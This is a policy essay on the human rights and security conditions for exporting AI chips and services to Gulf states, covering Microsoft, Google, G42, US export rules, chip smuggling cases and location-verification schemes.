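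Defenders of the sales can reasonably argue that today's contracts are mostly for lessons and permits, and that repression hardly depends on the newest model. Anthropic itself describes how Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang combined facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications, which they did without frontier American chatbots. Refusing to sell to Kazakhstan's schools would not affect surveillance cameras that already exist. The argument is weaker for large data centers, because the state can later run a more capable model on chips it bought for a harmless purpose.

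Critics also doubt that a seller can do much after the chips are in place. The seller can't easily repossess servers in another country, where the host state controls the land, the electricity and the police. Threatening to stop future deliveries gives the seller some leverage, because chips age and a government that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying. The threat is least effective against a ruler who already has enough computing power to monitor the population and doesn't care about having the best model.

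The strongest reply is that the seller can keep control. An American company can own and run the data center, keep the model weights encrypted and refuse to serve the security services. This answers much of the objection while the arrangement lasts. But it may not survive a real dispute, because the host government could seize the site, and the company would then have to choose between keeping its staff safe and protecting its chips.

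A country's form of government seems a poor reason to refuse it a school chatbot, but a fairly good reason to hesitate before providing large amounts of computing power, model weights or anything meant for its police. OpenAI's deals only partly follow that pattern. It has named only democracies as partners in cyber defense, but it began its program for countries by planning a very large data center in a monarchy.

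Whether a buyer is a democracy also doesn't reliably predict what it will do later. Elected governments sometimes dismantle the courts and agencies that restrain them, and they keep the chips they have already bought. OpenAI acknowledges that giving powerful AI to "any government" risks concentrating power. A seller that considered only whether the last election was fair would approve a new government that planned to cancel the next election, and might reject a monarchy that had treated its critics comparatively well.

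## Weighing a government's human rights record

A seller reviewing a government's human rights record considers how the government treats people and whether the product could help it treat them worse. Democracy ratings mostly cover how rulers win power and what restrains them, so the two checks can lead to opposite conclusions. Israel holds competitive elections, but in 2025 Microsoft cut off services to a unit of its defense ministry after reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, who can't vote in those elections. By contrast, a hospital in an absolute monarchy could probably use a model to read X-rays without violating anyone's rights.

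### The UN Guiding Principles

Google and Microsoft refer in their policies to the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, a company should respect human rights wherever it operates, even if the local government does not. Its main task is human rights due diligence, which means checking before and after a sale whether its product may contribute to abuses. The principles are not a treaty, and national law still settles most questions of legal liability.

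The seller first works out who could suffer and how. It should consult the people at risk or, if it can't, independent experts such as human rights defenders. In a country that jails critics, people may be too frightened to speak to an American company, so the seller may have to rely on exiles and outside researchers.

The seller then judges how severe each possible harm is by how grave it is, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could put it right afterward. If the seller can't deal with every risk at once, it should start with the most severe ones and those that would become permanent if it waited.

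The seller's next step depends on its part in the harm. A company that causes an abuse should stop it. One that contributes to an abuse should end its contribution and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the abuser's behavior, to reduce the remaining harm. The hardest case is a company that has not contributed to an abuse but whose product is directly linked to it through a customer. That company should weigh its leverage, the severity of the abuse, how much it depends on the customer, and whether leaving would itself hurt people.

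A seller with too little leverage can try to gain more, for instance by acting with other suppliers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship. The principles do not require it to leave, but if it stays, it should be able to show what it is doing about the abuse. It should also track the results and, where the risks are severe, publish enough for outsiders to judge its response.

Under the principles, any benefit that AI sales bring to ordinary citizens does not offset a failure to respect rights. Providing an AI tutor for a million students would not make up for a surveillance contract with the same government, though the students' interests would still count if the seller were deciding whether to withdraw the tutor.

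The responsibility of a company that sells a general-purpose product is less clear. Smith, Hart and colleagues (2023), in *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies*, examined sales to US police and immigration agencies. They concluded that Microsoft mostly supplies platforms on which others build, which lessens its responsibility for abuses, but they could not say by how much. Where Microsoft's consultants had helped build a system, as they did for the New York police, they found that the company had at least a duty to reduce the harm. By that reasoning, a developer that helps a ministry build a custom tool takes on more responsibility than one that sells it ordinary chatbot accounts.

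### Human rights in US export law

Human rights became part of the EAR mainly through controls on "crime control" items, such as police equipment. Until October 2020, BIS generally looked favorably on applications to export these items unless there was civil disorder in the region or evidence that the importing government might have violated human rights.

Under BIS's *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020), reviewers consider whether there is a risk that someone will use the item to violate or abuse human rights, including through censorship, surveillance or detention, rather than considering the government's past record. The abuser can be a private company or a government. BIS also extended the policy to nearly every other item that needs a license, if the recipient could use it "specifically to violate or abuse human rights".

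This policy covers AI chips whenever they need a license, so BIS could consider human rights before letting a Saudi state company buy 10,000 H200s. But it is unclear how the word "specifically" applies to a national data center, which may serve banks, universities and the police on the same machines. Outsiders can't tell whether BIS looks for a planned abuse, in which case nearly all such data centers would pass, or for a realistic possibility of abuse, in which case many would fail.

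Under this policy, only exports that require a license get a human rights review. Most hosted access is therefore left out, because BIS has traditionally not treated it as an export. Most model weights are probably left out too, since BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule's license requirement for them and has since dropped it. BIS-approved buyers in the UAE can also receive chips without a license, and BIS did not mention human rights when it gave its reasons in July 2026 for favoring the UAE.

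The Entity List names particular organizations rather than whole countries. In October 2019, BIS listed 28 Chinese organizations over repression in Xinjiang, including police bodies, the camera maker Hikvision and the facial recognition company SenseTime. It listed NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware, in November 2021. Listing a police bureau doesn't stop a sale to a state data center company in the same country, unless the exporter knows that the bureau is a party to the deal.

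### What the companies publish

Google's *Human Rights* commits the company to the Guiding Principles and describes board oversight and human rights impact assessments, but it does not name any country that Google has assessed. Ranking Digital Rights, which grades technology companies, credits Google with a clear commitment to privacy and free expression but criticizes its AI principles because they are not based on international human rights standards.

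Microsoft publishes more, including an annual human rights report and a summary of its assessment of generative AI. It also released the full assessment of its sales to American police, although the assessors left out military customers and specific contracts. Microsoft's *Operating datacenters in countries or regions with human rights challenges* describes reducing risk by leaving out certain services, certain technologies such as facial recognition, or certain customers such as police. Microsoft can therefore restrict a sale instead of refusing it. But the document doesn't list which limits apply in which country, so a Saudi dissident can't learn from it whether the police may rent Microsoft's servers.

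According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, 38 percent of major technology companies publish AI principles, and none disclose the results of their human rights impact assessments. Microsoft has published some results, so "none" seems too strong unless the Alliance counts only more complete disclosures.

The AI developers have a shorter record. On May 5, 2026, Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the human rights risks of military uses of generative AI. OpenAI replied a week later that human rights and "democratic security" were deeply interconnected. Anthropic had not replied when Amnesty's *Global* (2026) appeared. Amnesty had not corresponded with either company on the subject before, so Anthropic's silence is weak evidence of its policies. OpenAI's reply doesn't show how it judges its Gulf partners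 either, because Amnesty had asked about military use.

### Surveillance in Saudi Arabia and the UAE

Much of the evidence on Saudi Arabia concerns spying on critics. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2021), a joint statement by 32 organizations, collects several cases. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research center, concluded with high confidence that spyware had infected the phone of a Saudi activist in Canada in 2018. The spyware let its operator read the activist's messages and emails and control the phone's microphone and camera. That year, an Amnesty employee also received a message with a link that would have installed Pegasus spyware.

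The Saudi case most relevant to a cloud or AI company involved employees with permission to see user data, not hackers. Encryption and strong firewalls do little against such employees. In 2019, US prosecutors charged two Twitter employees with spying for Saudi Arabia by looking up dissidents' private data, and a jury convicted one of them in 2022. The Saudi authorities also unmasked an anonymous Twitter critic, Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, and a court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in April 2021.

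The best-known spyware target in the UAE is Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist. Citizen Lab reported in 2016 that someone had tried to put Pegasus on his phone, and judged the Emirati government the likely operator. An Emirati court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2018 over his social media posts. Both governments denied misusing spyware in July 2021, after newspapers reported on a long list of possible Pegasus targets.

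The UAE has been accused of sending arms through Chad to the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army. A UN panel of experts described the accusations as credible in early 2024. The UAE denies arming the group. Sudan sued the UAE at the International Court of Justice in 2025 for complicity in genocide. The court dismissed the case that May because it lacked jurisdiction, and did not rule on the facts.

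The surveillance cases matter most to a seller of models, because a model can search intercepted messages. If the Sudan accusations are true, the UAE passed weapons to a group accused of atrocities while denying it, and a chip seller would have reason to doubt the UAE's promises about who will use the chips.

### Google's Saudi cloud region

In December 2020, Google announced that it would set up a cloud region, a group of data centers, in Saudi Arabia with the state oil company Saudi Aramco. The next month, the digital rights group Access Now and a Canadian legal clinic wrote to Google to ask what due diligence it had done. Human Rights Watch wrote in February to ask how Google would vet employees who could see the data, and what it would do about government requests that were legal in Saudi Arabia but violated international standards.

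Google replied that it had commissioned an independent human rights assessment and had acted on the problems the assessment found, but it didn't say what the problems or the actions were. In May 2021, the 32 organizations called on Google to halt the project until it could publicly show how it would reduce the risks. They asked it to consult human rights groups from the region, publish a summary of the findings, and state which kinds of government requests it would refuse.

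In 2022, shareholders in Alphabet, Google's parent company, voted down a proposal for a human rights assessment of such data centers, although 57.6 percent of independent shareholders' votes supported it, according to Access Now's *Google's plans in Saudi Arabia*. PRI's *Human Rights Assessment of Data Center Siting at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* records total support of 17.31 percent for a proposal from the same campaign group. Alphabet's founders hold shares with ten votes each, which probably explains much of the gap.

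In another shareholder proposal, the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2023) complained that neither the Saudi assessment nor the resulting steps were public. Alphabet did not respond when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre asked it about that year's human rights proposals. The cloud region opened in November 2023.

Google may have done a careful assessment and imposed strict conditions, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the assessment changed anything. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of Google's safeguards could help someone defeat them. Google could still have said which kinds of government request it would refuse without revealing how its security works.

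Microsoft announced its own plans for a Saudi data center in February 2023. When Human Rights Watch raised similar concerns, Microsoft insisted that its answers stay off the record, according to Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia* (2023). In a public letter that April, Microsoft (2023) said the project would be consistent with its commitment to fundamental rights and pointed to its general policy on data centers.

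### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft sells the Israeli defense ministry software, cloud storage and AI services such as translation. After employees protested, the company reviewed the relationship, interviewing dozens of staff and hiring an outside firm. Microsoft (2025) announced in May that it had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

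On August 6, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and messages. They never opened the Israeli defense ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy.

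This time they found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On September 25, Microsoft disabled the subscriptions involved. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees that the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians anywhere. He also credited the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments.

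Microsoft had reviewed the same customer twice within months and reached different conclusions, largely because journalists had told it where to look. Both reviews came after the sale. According to the Guardian report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*, the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands before Microsoft acted, within days of the first article, and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

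Withdrawing the services probably did more to end Microsoft's involvement than to end the surveillance. Suppliers would have more leverage if they all refused the same work. Microsoft, Amazon and other cloud companies have signed the Trusted Cloud Principles, which Microsoft says commit them to consistent human rights standards when they compete for business. The reported plan to move the recordings to Amazon suggests that the unit did not expect this commitment to be an obstacle.

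The dispute continued after the withdrawal. In December 2025, Microsoft shareholders rejected a proposal to assess how well the company's due diligence worked, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). In May 2026, EFF (2026), an American digital rights group, joined four other organizations in asking Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses.

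*Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that Microsoft closed the inquiry on June 4, 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* leaves the findings unchanged and sets out five areas of reform. The most important is a stronger review before Microsoft signs national security contracts. Microsoft also plans to reconsider existing work when circumstances change, such as when a war begins, and has given employees an anonymous way to report concerns.

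These reforms address the right weakness, but Microsoft has not explained what the new review will involve or what would make it refuse a contract. IPJC (2026), a faith-based group, argues in a shareholder proposal that the case showed Microsoft's due diligence to be ineffective and that the company may be unable to identify similar abuses elsewhere. The second point is credible because Microsoft's first review found nothing.

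Microsoft could turn off subscriptions and examine billing records. A chip maker would have had neither option, so it has to do most of its human rights work before delivery.

### Sorting citizens' complaints

Suppose a government has jailed some of its critics. One of its ministries receives 500,000 complaints a year about bad roads, late pensions, bribery and police violence. The ministry wants a hosted model to label each complaint by subject and urgency and send it to the right office. The product seems harmless, and it could help people get answers much sooner.

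The developer first has to consider how the system could hurt someone. A complaint about a bribe might reach the official who took it. The ministry might later ask for complaints hostile to the government to be labeled, which would create a list of critics. The model might also misread a minority language and give complaints written in it low priority. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* points out that deployers' choices about where and how to use a model can create risks, so testing the model alone would miss some of these problems.

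Rough numbers can help the developer set priorities. If 2 percent of complaints accuse a particular official, and the model sends 1 percent of those to that official's own office, then

500,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 100

people a year could face retaliation. Many more people would suffer from a misfiled pension claim, but the ministry can pay a late pension and can't undo a beating. The developer should deal with the 100 first, perhaps by having every complaint against an official go straight to an independent inspector.

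| Question | Evidence | Finding that should stop the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the complaints? | Data-sharing agreements, the law on police access, a list of user accounts | The security services can search them by name |
| What labels will the model apply? | The contract, the instructions given to the model | The ministry insists on labels for political views, religion or loyalty |
| What happened to people who complained before? | Court records, interviews with lawyers, exiles and rights groups | Officials have punished complainants, and the ministry won't protect their identities |
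| Does the model serve everyone equally well? | Tests on real complaints in each language and dialect | It buries one group's urgent complaints, and the ministry won't have people check them |
| Can people challenge a mistake? | A trial in which outsiders file complaints and follow them | Complaints that the model rejects never reach a human being |
| Can the developer detect misuse? | Audit rights, a record of changes to the labels | The ministry refuses any outside check |

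The ministry's own assurances should count for little on the first and third questions, because it has a stake in the answers. The tests in the fourth and fifth rows are easier to trust because the developer can run them itself or hire someone to run them.

The findings will often be mixed. Suppose two people were imprisoned three years ago for complaining about the police, but the ministry agrees to remove names from complaints before they reach the model, deny the police access to the system and allow an audit. The developer could then start with complaints about roads and pensions and exclude those against officials. Most citizens would still benefit, and the system would not handle the complaints most likely to put someone in prison.

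The contract should state what would trigger a suspension, such as a request for political labels or the arrest of someone over a complaint. The developer also needs a way to learn when one of these things happens. If it promises not to read the ministry's data, as Microsoft does with its customers, an independent auditor could read a sample instead. Without either kind of review, the developer would have to rely on journalists to discover abuse.

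Finally, the developer should publish the main conditions, leaving out anything that could identify a complainant. Citizens who know that the police are not allowed to see the complaints can then report an officer who quotes from one.

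## Setting security conditions and guarding against diversion

A buyer that passes all these checks may still have to accept conditions on how it guards the chips and who else may use them. The main purpose of these conditions is to prevent diversion. Someone can ship the chips to a barred buyer, the data center's operator can rent computing time to one, or a thief can copy the weights of a model running there. An inspector might notice a missing server, but the only evidence of rented time is in records, usually the operator's own. Copying weights may leave no trace, and nobody can take the copies back.

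The conditions in the table come from government statements, export rules and company promises. They belong to different deals, so a particular buyer may face only some of them.

| Condition | What it should prevent | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded buildings and secure networks | Theft of chips or weights | An employee with permission to enter can still steal |
| An American company runs the site | The buyer giving others access on its own authority | The host state controls the land, power and police |
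| No Chinese network equipment, and screened staff | Spying through the equipment or by employees | Suppliers and staff change after the review |
| Checks on the data center's own customers | Renting to a barred company | A front company can hide its owner |
| Limits on remote use | A barred company training a model from abroad | The company can split its work among several data centers |
| Chip counts and location checks | Shipping the chips elsewhere | Neither identifies the person using the chip |
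| Reports to BIS | Problems going unnoticed | The buyer writes the reports |
| Matching investment in the United States | The largest data centers ending up abroad | It does nothing to protect chips already abroad |

Matching investment is more of an economic condition than a security one. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised it when the US approved advanced AI chip exports to his company, saying "What we build in the UAE, we will continue to match in the US" (quoted in *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports*). Such investment might improve security indirectly, because a buyer with valuable property in the United States has more to lose from breaking its promises.

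### Smuggled chips

In the largest recent prosecution, US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with smuggling at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). The servers came from Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds machines around Nvidia's chips.

The accused allegedly prepared to deceive inspectors. Super Micro's compliance staff counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors say the staff were looking at dummies that didn't work and the real machines had already gone to China. The indictment also describes a recording made that December, the day before Commerce Department officials came to inspect. It shows Willy Sun, a broker from Taiwan, and others using a hair dryer to switch serial number stickers. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered questions, according to EconoTimes'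 *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). He pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged the company.

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers built on Nvidia's B300 chip. They called a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan the "central figure". China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) describes the case as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports. Prosecutors say 74 of the servers reached China. At the standard eight chips per server, that would be about 590 chips.

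On October 1, US agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. He allegedly used false paperwork and sent the shipments through third countries (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). An FBI official said the Chinese government was the customer.

Some of the alleged disguises were crude. In a Tampa case, the buyer on paper was a real estate company that had never completed a property deal. A seller that had looked into the company's business would have had good reason to stop the sale. Prosecutors in Houston say Nvidia's markings were removed at a warehouse and the goods relabeled with an invented brand, SANDKYAN.

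Prosecutions can't show how much smuggling goes undetected. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and says some of the chips involved may have gone to China. That sum is several times the amount in the Super Micro case, but nobody has established how many of the chips were diverted.

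Prosecutors have not accused any Gulf state company in these cases. Unlike a front company, which can disappear after one shipment, Humain and G42 have large, known sites and want to keep buying chips for years, so shipping chips to China would put all their later orders at risk. For sovereign customers of that size, renting out computing time is probably the greater danger, because it is a normal part of their business.

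### Rented chips

A barred company can still use chips over the internet even when every chip is accounted for. To prevent this, the chips' operator has to know who its customers are. Researchers proposed rules for this well before the US government adopted any.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of anyone buying enough computing power to develop a frontier model, as banks must do for their clients. The computing threshold would change with the technology, so that ordinary customers could avoid the paperwork. Egan and Heim argued that the scheme would allow finer control than a ban on chip sales, because a cloud company can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut the customer off at any time.

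Heim and colleagues developed the proposal in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). Cloud companies would protect the models on their machines, keep records, verify what customers do, and act against those who break the rules. They can do much of this without reading customers' data, because they already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long. That is often enough to tell whether a customer is training a very large model.

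BIS has since adopted parts of the idea. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China requires the recipient to have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures that keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. The November rule extends customer checks to data centers worldwide. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

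The November rule also applies after delivery. A data center operator that starts renting significant computing power to Chinese companies a year after its chips arrive needs a license, even if it had no such plan when it bought them. Operators that were already doing this when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or risk losing future chip supplies. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopping site or social network shows its users, because it doesn't consider them the same kind of threat.

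For a data center with 10,000 H200 chips, the share of total TPP that falls under the rule's threshold is:

12 million ÷ 158 million = 0.076

The operator could therefore rent Chinese companies about 7.6 percent of its capacity before it needed a license under this provision. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centers working as one system count together, so the operator can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among several linked buildings. But a Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of five unrelated operators. It could easily run copies of a finished model on those chips, although training one large model across all five operators would be slow and difficult.

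Egan and Heim wanted the government to know about frontier development by any customer, partly for safety reasons. The BIS rule is narrower because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters, so a Saudi or Brazilian company could rent the whole data center without reaching the threshold.

BIS also threatens import restrictions, new license requirements or a more restrictive Country Group for countries that tolerate evasion. These penalties may deter a state-owned data center more than a fine would, because they would hurt its owner along with the rest of the country's economy.

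### Stolen weights

Guarding model weights is harder when a developer runs its model in a foreign country. *OpenAI for Countries: Our Approach to Security*, a short paper, describes how OpenAI intends to guard them there and makes three commitments.

The first is "multilayered model security". OpenAI says it will protect its models with hardware-backed security, strong cryptography and a "zero-trust" network, which checks every request, even those from inside the building. It also promises to guard against physical intrusion, dishonest staff and supply-chain tampering, and to strengthen its defenses as its models become more capable. Hardware-backed encryption can stop someone who steals a disk from reading the model's weights, but it offers less protection against an engineer with permission to load the model.

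OpenAI therefore also promises strict oversight of personnel. It says nobody will get access to its information systems, intellectual property or models without its direct approval, and that it will monitor and audit those who have access, partly with its own models. This lets OpenAI deny access to the partner government's technicians. The commitment would be hard to keep if the host government insisted on access for its own staff, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it would then shut the service down.

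Finally, OpenAI will evaluate the risks before each deployment of a new model. It accepts that some advanced models may be too risky for "certain deployment environments", so a country could have a Stargate data center and still not have the newest model hosted there. This may be the most useful of the three commitments because OpenAI can keep it without anyone's cooperation, whereas even good security can fail once the weights are in the country.

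The paper leaves out much of what an export official would want to know. OpenAI doesn't say how it will screen a data center's other customers, count the chips or let an outsider test its defenses. It says it is talking to the US agencies that oversee export controls, and it includes partner countries' investment in its American data centers among its commitments. The omissions are partly reasonable, since OpenAI's partners may own and operate the chips, but the paper doesn't specify who will do the necessary screening and counting.

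### Microsoft and G42

The best-known conditions on a Gulf buyer came from a private investment. In April 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 in exchange for a minority stake and a board seat for Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which is a contract between the companies rather than the governments. They wrote it in close consultation with the US and Emirati governments and gave assurances to both.

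US officials worried mainly about G42's ties to China. Under the deal, G42 was to remove Chinese equipment from its operations and stop using Huawei telecom gear, according to a New York Times report cited by The Financial Express. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024), citing Bloomberg, reports that G42 had already reached an understanding with the Commerce Department in 2023 to reduce its presence in China. US officials feared that China could spy through Huawei's equipment, a claim Huawei has long denied.

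G42 also agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. This replaced a supplier Washington distrusted with one it could regulate. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, then a White House official, called working with Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei "generally a positive development".

Microsoft gave more detail in November 2025, in *Microsoft's $15.2 billion USD investment in the UAE*. Both companies must meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks. Microsoft said it had consulted members of both parties in Congress, changed the draft in response, and built a compliance system based on auditing standards. It listed the subjects the agreement covers but did not say which customers G42 must refuse, who does the audits or what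 the audits have found.

Microsoft credits its security work for the export licenses it won under Presidents Biden and Trump. Those licenses had conditions, which the Trump administration updated. Microsoft says it uses the chips to provide models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. This probably means that copies of some closed American models are already in the UAE, in data centers that Microsoft runs. If so, their weights could be stolen there whether or not OpenAI finishes its own project.

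Microsoft is well placed to enforce the agreement because it is a large American company with engineers on site, a seat on G42's board and much to lose in Washington if chips or models leak. It can probably notice a problem sooner than a BIS officer who visits occasionally. But Microsoft is also G42's shareholder and supplier, so exposing a serious breach would damage its investment. An independent auditor reporting directly to BIS would have less reason to conceal one.

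### Checking where a chip is

The Super Micro case suggests that inspectors need a more reliable way to identify a chip than a sticker. G42 says it plans to continuously verify the location of its American chips and use cryptography to track how much computing they do.

One way to check location relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

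maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a computer in Abu Dhabi sends a request to a chip and receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Shanghai is about 6,500 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so a reply from there would take at least 65 milliseconds.

Timing a chip's reply to a signal gives a limit on how far away the chip can be. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed up the signal, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but not much nearer. A dummy server would fail the check because it lacks the chip's key, and swapping stickers would not help. But if someone extracts the key, another computer near Abu Dhabi could answer for a chip that has been moved elsewhere. The check also works only while the chip is switched on and connected, so inspectors would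 have to treat a long silence as a warning.

G42 already has what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment for these chips, developed under both governments' guidance. The company says it includes access controls, staff screening, continuous logging and separation from G42's other systems, in line with the US government's standard catalog of security measures. The location and usage tracking would supplement these measures. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the approach could be "unprecedented", according to circuit.news' *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*.

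Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the State Department considered the existing environment operational, but G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the tracking system. G42 describes the system as its own plan and doesn't say whether US officials would see the raw data or only G42's reports. If G42 controls the computer that sends the challenges and records the answers, US officials still have to trust G42.

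Even a perfect location check would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Abu Dhabi and using them over the internet, because the chips would be where they should be.

### Conditions nobody can read

When the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and Humain in November 2025, it said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* doesn't list them. It says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still open at the time.

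The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that supports the sales, called this a "vague mandate" in a January 2026 memo and asked Commerce to publish the requirements. Its reasons were largely commercial. Chip makers and data center operators want to know what they must build before they invest. Publishing the requirements would also let outsiders see whether Saudi Arabia and the UAE face the same standards.

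BIS has published its main conditions for selling H200-class chips to China, so the public knows more about what a Chinese buyer must accept than about what a Saudi buyer must. Commerce may not want to tell thieves exactly how a site is protected, but BIS could presumably publish a similar list for the Gulf without revealing those details.

It is also unclear how far the conditions still apply in the UAE. BIS usually attaches conditions to a license, and since July 2026 the Emirati government and G42 have not needed one for AI chips. The Federal Register rule behind this change lists no security conditions for the chips, although the general bans on certain users and uses remain. BIS will consider a new applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record" before approving it, but doesn't say what standard the applicant must meet. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research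 center CSET, describes an earlier scheme that also approved data center operators in advance but included "rigorous compliance measures." The Gulf conditions may still apply through agreements between the governments, which outsiders can't read.

Secrecy would matter less if BIS had a strong enforcement record. The November rule followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, according to a Reuters story published in The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). BIS has promised ongoing monitoring of G42 and Humain, but nobody outside the government and the companies can check whether it happens.

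### Misuse by the buyer itself

The conditions in the table are designed to keep the technology from America's rivals. A Gulf interior ministry could therefore meet nearly all of them, and count as a trusted user, while using its chips to search citizens' messages for dissent. The chips would be at the approved site, the network would contain no Huawei equipment, and no Chinese company would be renting computing time.

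Microsoft's agreement with G42 covers "responsible AI", which could include a ban on repressive uses, though Microsoft has not said that it does. An American operator could also refuse to serve the secret police. But the UAE's own agencies, including its armed forces, can now receive chips without a license, and an agency that runs its own machines does not need an operator's consent.

A developer can't enforce its usage policy if the ministry runs an open-weight model on its own chips. This weakens an argument that defenders of the current approach could make, that usage policies should deal with repression instead of security rules.

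The monitoring that G42 plans would help only a little. Records of how many chips someone used and for how long can reveal a large training run, but they can't distinguish a hospital's work from an intelligence agency's. Inspecting the work itself would show the difference, but few governments would agree to that because it would expose patients' records and state secrets to a foreign company.

Customer lists are a more promising place to start. An operator that already checks whether a customer has a Chinese parent could also check whether the customer is a police or intelligence agency, and report that to BIS or an independent auditor. This would cost very little and would at least show who was using the chips. A government determined to hide police or intelligence work could still run it through a civilian ministry's account.

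## How the United Arab Emirates was cleared

Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the UAE could have imported about 50,000 H200 chips over three years. Eighteen months later, its ministries and armed forces could import AI chips without a license, and BIS had announced no limit on the number. The UAE's rulers and form of government stayed the same, so neither can explain the change.

### American suspicion of G42

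US officials distrusted G42 mainly because of its ties to China. The company had used Huawei equipment, which it agreed to remove as part of Microsoft's 2024 investment. According to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*, the Biden administration allowed Microsoft's sales to the UAE only grudgingly, and G42 also had to cut ties with Chinese engineers. CEPA says the deal inspired the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted sales even to democratic allies such as Poland and Estonia.

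G42 could replace its own suppliers but couldn't remove Chinese companies from the country. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were still in the UAE in May 2025, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. That February, an anonymous source told Reuters that organized smugglers were sending AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE. One anonymous source is weak evidence, and the source did not accuse G42. But the UAE is a major shipping hub, and a smuggled server is easier to hide among so much cargo bound for other countries.

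Microsoft and Nvidia, which both had a great deal to sell in the Gulf, lobbied against the Biden limits. They argued that the limits would push American allies to buy from China, according to The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper. The Trump administration made much the same argument when it dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

### The May 2025 framework

The administration announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule the same week President Trump toured the Gulf. When he was in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025, the US and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation on AI and semiconductors. Its most visible part was a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in the UAE.

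The UAE mostly offered money in the deal. It had promised earlier that year to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and it now agreed to help fund American data centers. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that BIS also credits the UAE with commitments to protect sensitive US technology.

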